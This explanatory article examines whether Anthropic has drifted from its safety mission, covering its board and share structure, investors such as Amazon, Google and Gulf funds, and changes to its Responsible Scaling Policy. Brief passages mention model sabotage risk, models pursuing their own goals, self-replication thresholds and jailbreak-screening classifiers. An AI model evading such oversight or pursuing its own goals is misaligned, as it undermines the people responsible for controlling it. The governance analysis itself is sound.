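# Commercial pressure at Anthropic and the debate over mission drift

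## What did Anthropic promise, and what would count as drifting from it?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude language models. Chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where they had come to disagree with the leadership about safety. The company sells access to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general AI capability at the time. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a day after Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83.

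Anthropic tells investors and the public that it exists to make the arrival of powerful AI go well. Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei described an obsession with safety as "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Critics think the company has been gradually giving up its purpose under market pressure. Deciding who is right requires knowing fairly exactly what the founders promised.

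### The stated purpose and the argument behind it

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", carried out "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats this purpose on the cover of the prospectus. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the 2021 charter, which gave the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity.

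Both wordings make developing advanced AI part of the purpose, so building frontier models cannot by itself be a departure from it. The only restraint is the word "responsible", and the clause gives no standard for judging it, such as a condition for stopping or a limit on growth.

Anthropic's founders feared powerful AI but predicted that it would arrive whether or not they built it, because enough other companies and governments wanted it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers also start from the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. If powerful AI was coming anyway, the founders reasoned, some of the developers at the frontier should be people who worry about safety. Certain dangers appear only in the most capable models, and researchers can study them only if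 they have such a model. Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

Training frontier models costs far more than charitable donors are likely to supply, so the plan needs investors and customers. Commercial success pays for safety research and gives the company influence over its rivals. Dario Amodei calls this influence a race to the top, in which a safety-minded company that succeeds commercially pushes its competitors to raise their own standards. If customers and talented staff prefer the careful company, rivals have to copy its practices to keep up. Legislators can also require a safeguard more easily once one company has shown that it is affordable.

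Each step of the argument can fail. Anthropic's entry may have made its rivals hurry, in which case the company helped bring about what it took as given. The race to the top depends on the careful company influencing the careless ones, but competition could just as easily make the careful company less careful. The argument also doesn't specify how much money is enough, or how near the frontier is near enough.

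### What drift would look like

Anthropic is a hybrid organisation, meaning it pursues both a social purpose and commercial income. In 2014 the management scholars Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair wrote that the constant danger for such organisations is mission drift, the gradual loss of the social purpose under pressure to earn, and that boards have the main task of preventing it. They distinguished hybrids whose paying customers are the people they exist to help, such as microfinance lenders, from hybrids that use sales to fund separate social programmes. Anthropic fits neither kind neatly, because its customers buy the models whose risks the company says it exists to contain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* classes Anthropic as a business that exists primarily for a social mission. It contrasts the company with OpenAI,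 which it describes as now earning income that a nonprofit parent can spend on charity.

An organisation can change without drifting from its mission. In 2019 Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao pointed out a tension in the research: an organisation that acts out of line with its mission can lose its supporters' commitment, but it may have to act that way to survive in a changing environment. An organisation has drifted if it has changed its purpose, rather than only how it pursues that purpose. A homelessness charity that closes its shelters and pays people's rent instead is still housing homeless people. It has drifted if it starts renting its shelter rooms to students because they pay more.

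Mission drift is unusually hard to identify at Anthropic because the company's founding argument already treats money, market share and frontier models as means to its mission. A new investor, a faster release or a stock market listing would fit that argument and plain commercial ambition equally well. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing about Anthropic's motives from another funding round, and useful evidence has to come from occasions when safety and income conflict.

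One test is whether Anthropic kept a limit it had stated in advance once doing so required a sacrifice. A promise made before anyone knew what it would require is hard to reinterpret later as a mere detail of method. Most limits of this kind come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

The direction of the changes is also evidence of why they were made. A company that revises its rules because it has learned something would probably tighten some and loosen others. If nearly every revision gives managers more freedom, commercial pressure is the more likely explanation, although the first rules may simply have been too strict.

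Another question is who can overrule the managers. Outsiders can't see whether managers have good intentions, and those intentions can change without notice. Outsiders can rely more on a body with the votes, information and independence to stop a decision. Anthropic's charter and share structure bear directly on who has that power.

### Who holds the votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This legally protects the board if it turns down income for the sake of safety, but does not oblige it to do so in any particular case. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected humanity has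 no claim under these provisions. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as an attempt to fit corporate governance to the particular challenges of transformative AI. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The other three seats go to a general stockholder vote, and there the founders dominate. Just before the offering Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its co-founders own, the Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1% of the general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes the same division of seats from the final prospectus. The full set of share classes looks like this:

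| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
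| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' supervoting power would be the first extra voting power Anthropic's leaders had held. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two directors, investors holding preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four, according to a LessWrong post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Those investors have since lost their seat. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

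The founders' power is conditional. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows the split among Class A holders, and that the share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the LLC's seven members do not include Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder. After the share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower.

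The trust's independence depends on who sits on it. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In late October 2026 four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chaired the trust. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None of the four made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the trust looks like a good-governance body, not an AI safety one. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although a trustee does not need to be a machine-learning researcher to ask whether the company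 is keeping its word.

### How the trust can lose

Before the offering, critics focused on the possibility that investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) called the provision a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of investors. The charter did not contain this provision, as loops noted in October 2026, so it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published.

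The listing shifted the override power in that provision towards people inside the company. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can't win any general vote without them. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects well against an impatient fund manager but much less against the founders themselves, because their opponents would need to win over the staff.

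If Anthropic's trustees wanted to delay a finished model and its founders wanted to release it, the published share rights would give the trust no direct vote on the release. The trust would have to act through the directors it elects, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says it can stop company decisions. The board's role is also unsettled. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit mandate requiring deference to the board on such a question. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general expressly allows a safety committee of its nonprofit parent to halt a release.

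The trustees would have to persuade their four directors, who owe their duties to the corporation and cannot simply take instructions. If all four favour delay, they outvote the other three. In October 2026, though, one of the four seats was empty, so the same split would have produced a three-three tie. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken that tie under the charter then in force.

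If one of the trust's directors instead sides with the founders, the trustees can remove and replace that person, with one exception. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch, says one of the trust's four seats is "designated". When the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, KSL reports. So the trust controls three seats outright, the founders' share controls three, and employees could decide the seventh in a serious dispute.

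Nobody knows how Anthropic's employees would vote. Many joined for the mission, and many own stock whose value a delayed release could reduce. The one well-known precedent is discouraging for trustees. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had prompted the dismissal. The episode therefore shows how staff can defeat a board, but not how they would act in a dispute about safety.

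### The case for the design, and Tallarita's doubt

Anthropic defends the founders' share by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters reported the phrase from the filing, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprinted it. On this view, outside shareholders are the chief threat to the mission, and the people who wrote it are its natural guardians. Anthropic also wants room to correct its own mistakes, and KSL quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

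A serious argument for letting someone overrule the trust is that the people guarding a mission can be wrong. A trust that nobody could remove would be a stronger check but also a more dangerous one. Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, where an independent board oversaw the social mission after Unilever bought the business. In their account, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what the mission called for. Fortune (2026) reports that they prefer Anthropic's pre-listing model to OpenAI's, partly because investors could end the trust.

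Roberto Tallarita is an assistant professor at Harvard Law School. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors whom the law allows to consider other people's interests will mostly go on serving shareholders, because their pay, their careers and the threat of takeover all push them that way. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with Tallarita for Lawfare and considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit.

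Anthropic's structure addresses part of the 2020 argument. Public shareholders cannot vote out most of the directors, and no bidder can buy control without the founders' consent. But the financial incentive remains. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, by Lichtenberg's figures, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which weakens the personal motive, although a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they choose.

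## Who funds Anthropic, and what do the funders get?

Anthropic has to order computing power well before customers pay for the models built with it. Outside investors have covered the gap for most of the company's life, with unusually large investments from Amazon and Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the two companies' combined investment at roughly $51 billion. Both also sell Anthropic computing power and develop models that compete with Claude.

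### What Amazon and Google put in

Google invested first, in late 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that it paid $300 million for an estimated 10% stake, while the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023) put the investment at almost $400 million. Google added $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025, according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*.

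Amazon promised in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion at once. *Amazon steps up AI race with up to $4-B deal* reported that either company could trigger the other $2.75 billion, which Amazon paid in March 2024. Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In return, Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main provider for critical work. Anthropic said in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that its governance had not changed and that the trust would continue to guide it.

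In November 2024, Amazon doubled its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion (Fortune, 2024). AWS also became Anthropic's main training partner, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would train and run future models on chips Amazon designs. Moving a model to another company's chips takes a lot of engineering, so this promise ties Anthropic to Amazon more closely than renting servers would.

The sums grew much larger in April 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon disclosed that the $20 billion depends on "certain commercial milestones", which Anthropic's announcement did not mention. On 24 April Google agreed to invest $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, with $30 billion to follow if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's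 *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic filed the contracts in October but blacked out the targets. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the contracts link Google's money to revenue and Amazon's to computing capacity.

Google bought another $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO. Zinner explains that the purchase counted toward $20 billion Google had already offered on certain conditions, so Anthropic received half of that money early and without having to meet the conditions.

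Much of the money Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic returns to them as payment for computing. Citing the final prospectus, Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". That is about six times the roughly $18 billion Amazon has invested and nearly four times Google's roughly $33 billion. The two companies also have a paper profit of about $260 billion on their shares. They take a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces, where they can see Anthropic's prices and terms.

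### Votes and dependence

Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all of it in the non-voting stock that Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. Contracts also limit how much they can own. Fortune (2026) found in court documents that Google's stake is capped at 15%. A similar cap currently stops Amazon from converting most of its remaining notes into stock. Without it, Amazon would own 23.6%, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

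A company without votes can still influence another if it supplies something the other cannot do without. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined both partnerships for such influence in 2024. Its test was "material influence", the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not appear to have material influence over Anthropic. Google had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ. Anthropic had also spread its computing, sales and funding across several companies, apparently to avoid depending on one. The CMA read a large volume of internal documents and found that most contact between the two firms was technical.

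The CMA did not decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists similar consultation rights, which the CMA accepted could contribute to material influence. The CMA closed the case because Anthropic's British turnover was under £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small.

Anthropic was a far smaller business at the time of both decisions. Amazon had invested $4 billion when the CMA reviewed its investment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same months of 2025. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".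 Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, sees "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has perhaps the most direct hold on the company. Rijo reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent, at 9% interest, or 13% during a "breach period" under the contract. This makes Broadcom a lender to Anthropic as well as its lessor, and it has also been a shareholder since November.

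None of this shows that a supplier has pressed Anthropic to release a model, and Zinner gives the same warning about the contracts. The suppliers' interests are also mixed. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google would gain as a rival and lose as a shareholder, and it would collect its minimum payments in any case. The revenue targets are more worrying because they make some funding depend directly on growth. A manager deciding whether to delay a product would know that doing so could also delay money from Google.

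### The Gulf message

Anthropic was once more selective about investors. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But another Gulf investor, a state investment company from Abu Dhabi, bought the largest block, paying about $500 million to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic.

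That October Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do for the world. He argued that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the ...", and that they should do this by securing the supply chain, moving fast and keeping the most important chips from their adversaries.

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and reported it the next day. Amodei conceded that the deals would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

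Amodei began by arguing that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more to invest. The figure is believable, since the region's state funds manage trillions of dollars, but it is a poor guide to how much they would invest in Anthropic on Anthropic's terms. Amodei worried that the largest sums might come only with conditions he did not want to accept, and guessed that Anthropic could still get many billions without accepting them.

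Amodei argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. That was a reasonable fear in July 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and some rivals were planning to spend more than that on data centres. The argument looks weaker now, because investors from elsewhere turned out to be eager. Mowshowitz calculates from the October 2026 filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. With that much unspent, it could probably have done without the Gulf money. Amodei could answer that he had no way of knowing this in 2025, and that a large cash reserve helps persuade suppliers to sign long contracts.

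Amodei also held that the stake could be purely financial. He distinguished taking Gulf money from building large data centres in the Gulf, which Anthropic had opposed. He worried that authoritarian states might use AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A government with a data centre on its soil physically controls the chips and perhaps has a chance to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Shares give a government a claim on profits, but on their own they are little help in gaining military dominance or leverage.

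Investors can still gain influence by funding Anthropic, as Amodei admitted. An investor who might join the next funding round has soft power over a company that needs one. His approach was to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. Nothing outside the company enforces this. The CMA describes the same risk with lenders, who may influence a company by threatening to withdraw credit. Anthropic's stock market listing has since reduced the risk, because the company can now sell shares to almost anyone.

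Lastly, Amodei judged the harm to be real but bearable, because the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Qatar were already immensely rich and further profits would change little about how they govern. This argument is easier to accept for one investment than as a general rule. Amodei said that other AI companies seemed willing to run their largest training jobs in the Gulf, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage it had to make up. The same reasoning would justify Gulf data centres once refusing them became expensive enough.

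Critics called the message a reversal because a company that wanted democracies to control AI was now asking autocracies to fund it. Amodei had expected the charge of hypocrisy. He replied that it is consistent to want a rule that binds everybody and, if the rule fails, to reluctantly do what everybody else does. This argument holds for data centres, where Anthropic had asked the government for a common rule, but it is weaker for the Saudi decision, when Anthropic turned buyers away without waiting for its rivals to do the same. However, Amodei's message concerned the Emirates and Qatar, whose money Anthropic had never publicly promised to refuse, so the company had relaxed its standards without breaking a stated limit.

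Funds from both countries soon invested. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the message. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Anthropic announced only the total for each round. The two rounds raised $43 billion from all investors together, so the Gulf funds' share was well below $100 billion.

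MGX may not be a "purely financial" investor. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, and MGX helped found Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture.

### What slowing down would cost

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion at pricing (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The underwriters then bought extra shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale.

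In the short run, this money makes slowing down easier. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, and that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic could pay all of those from the new cash and have about $46 billion left, without using its earlier reserves or customer income.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and it has enough cash to cover losses of that size for many years. The slowdown in growth is more revealing. Revenue rose about 47% on the previous quarter, after rising about 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz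 links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. If that is right, falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth sharply, though revenue still rose by nearly half.

A company that delays a new model can keep selling its old ones, so a short pause threatens growth more than existing income. Shareholders have paid for that growth, since the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still issue, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but if they sell, the share price could fall, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff.

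Anthropic's spending commitments make a long slowdown much harder than a short one. Fortune puts the total at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those payments only if it keeps growing fast, finds more investors or persuades suppliers to renegotiate. Its founders had justified growth as a means to safety, but Anthropic now also needs growth to pay for contracts it chose to sign, whatever its managers later conclude about the risks.

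Employees also have a great deal of money at stake. Cape Fear Advisors added up the shares that Anthropic may still issue. Excluding those reserved for Amazon's notes, the total is about 3.4 billion shares, worth some $280 billion at the offer price. Staff could still receive at most this much in options and unvested stock, because the total also includes shares for matching donations and past acquisitions. Staff own other shares outright. A delay that hurt the share price would cost them money, and anyone who resigned in protest would normally give up unvested stock.

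Many employees have promised part of their wealth to charity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the possible total from staff pledges, company matches and a new Public Benefit Fund at $156 billion. These pledges weaken employees' personal motive for a quick release, as the founders' pledges do for them. Employees may also have to vote if the board and the trust disagree over the trust's designated board seat. Rijo notes that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor, so someone who left for a rival over safety would have no vote.

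## Has Anthropic kept its limits on building and releasing frontier models?

Anthropic's spending commitments give it strong reasons to keep releasing models. It has also set limits on itself, informally at first and since September 2023 in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its record on those limits is some of the best evidence of how it behaves when caution conflicts with its commercial interests.

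### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, by which time the gap between Claude and rival products had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic probably lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot by waiting. Anthropic explained the delay in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay also published in March 2023, and wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

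The evidence for that one delay is solid, but the evidence for a wider promise not to push the frontier comes from recollection. Several people in AI safety remembered hearing that Anthropic would keep up with the best models but not overtake them. In the most specific account, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood from Dario Amodei that no Anthropic launch would meaningfully advance the frontier. No written version of this assurance is publicly known.

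The dispute over these memories began on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as beating OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Defenders answered that it had never made such a commitment in public, and that Opus was barely ahead, since Anthropic had compared it mainly with GPT-4's scores from its launch a year earlier. An unwritten promise about "meaningful" advances is too vague to show that Anthropic broke it. But Anthropic was now using a lead over the field to sell a model, which was plainly a change in attitude from 2022, when it held a model back partly because that model was ahead of the field.

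### If-then rules and their exceptions

Version 1.0 of the RSP, issued in September 2023, set limits that Anthropic (2026) describes as if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more capable ones. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

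In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or release if the required safeguards were not ready. This commitment made the policy a constraint on the company, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still includes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause back to the first version of the policy. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then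 have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Careless competitors are far more common than imminent catastrophes, so the pause commitment became much easier to escape.

Anthropic loosened other rules in Version 2.0. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the maximum time allowed between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. But Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and required new reports on capabilities and safeguards. In Version 2.1, in March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

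In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small lapses in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do.

In version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, or by any insider working for a state. The earlier wording had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause than a dishonest employee. That may be true, but Anthropic had had twenty months to notice it and changed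 the rule just before it would have applied.

The launch of Opus 4 also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company applied the safeguards without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This was the first time the policy required a major upgrade, and Anthropic kept most of its promise but scaled back the rest.

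### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. It will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it moved the tougher standards for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades publicly but does not treat as binding. In October 2026 it met one of these goals, an automated way to find jailbreaks, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

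Williams and Freund compare the starting points of the old and new policies. Under the old policy, a sufficiently dangerous model required Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND that is meant to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic could drop below that level if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from ASL-3 security and strengthens it only if other companies strengthen theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead.

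If a rival is careless, both policies can lead to the same outcome. They differ most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, because the old default was to stop and the new default is to continue. Anthropic admits in version 3.4 that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for doing more apply.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The ambiguous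 evidence made it hard to persuade other companies or Washington to act.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued that sufficient regulation looked unlikely and that the highest security standards were not yet achievable. Anthropic likewise quotes RAND's view that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But Anthropic moved Level 4 into its recommendations, and the difficulty of Level 5 does not explain that choice. The argument from incentives is better, because when crossing a threshold could mean a costly pause, Anthropic had a reason to decide that no model had crossed it.

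Events that February illustrate this problem. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of progress. As with the insider rule, Anthropic relaxed a requirement when a model was close to triggering it.

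Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new policy, fearing that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks might weaken theirs. A pause would also have alarmed governments far more than Anthropic admitting in a report that risk was high. Some people felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe that the pause was binding despite the escape clause. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. It could also have added modest binding promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

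They became more favourable on closer study. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard then in place, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair judgement of the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but they give little weight to the years in which the company was trusted because it had made a firm promise. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore never broke the pause commitment, because it withdrew it before it was tested.

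### Later versions and outside review

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.3, in May, adjusted the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the AI research threshold so that Anthropic will not count it as met if AI is dramatically speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by as much. It also guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

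Version 3.2, at the end of April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, a larger role in checking the company's work. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Since version 3.0, both the board and the trust have had to approve the report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. This is the closest the policy comes to giving the trustees a veto. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its approval.

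Outside reviewers have been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

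### Mythos Preview and the research threshold

Anthropic's most striking restraint in 2026, which did not come from the RSP, was to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The model, announced in April, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Amodei later wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

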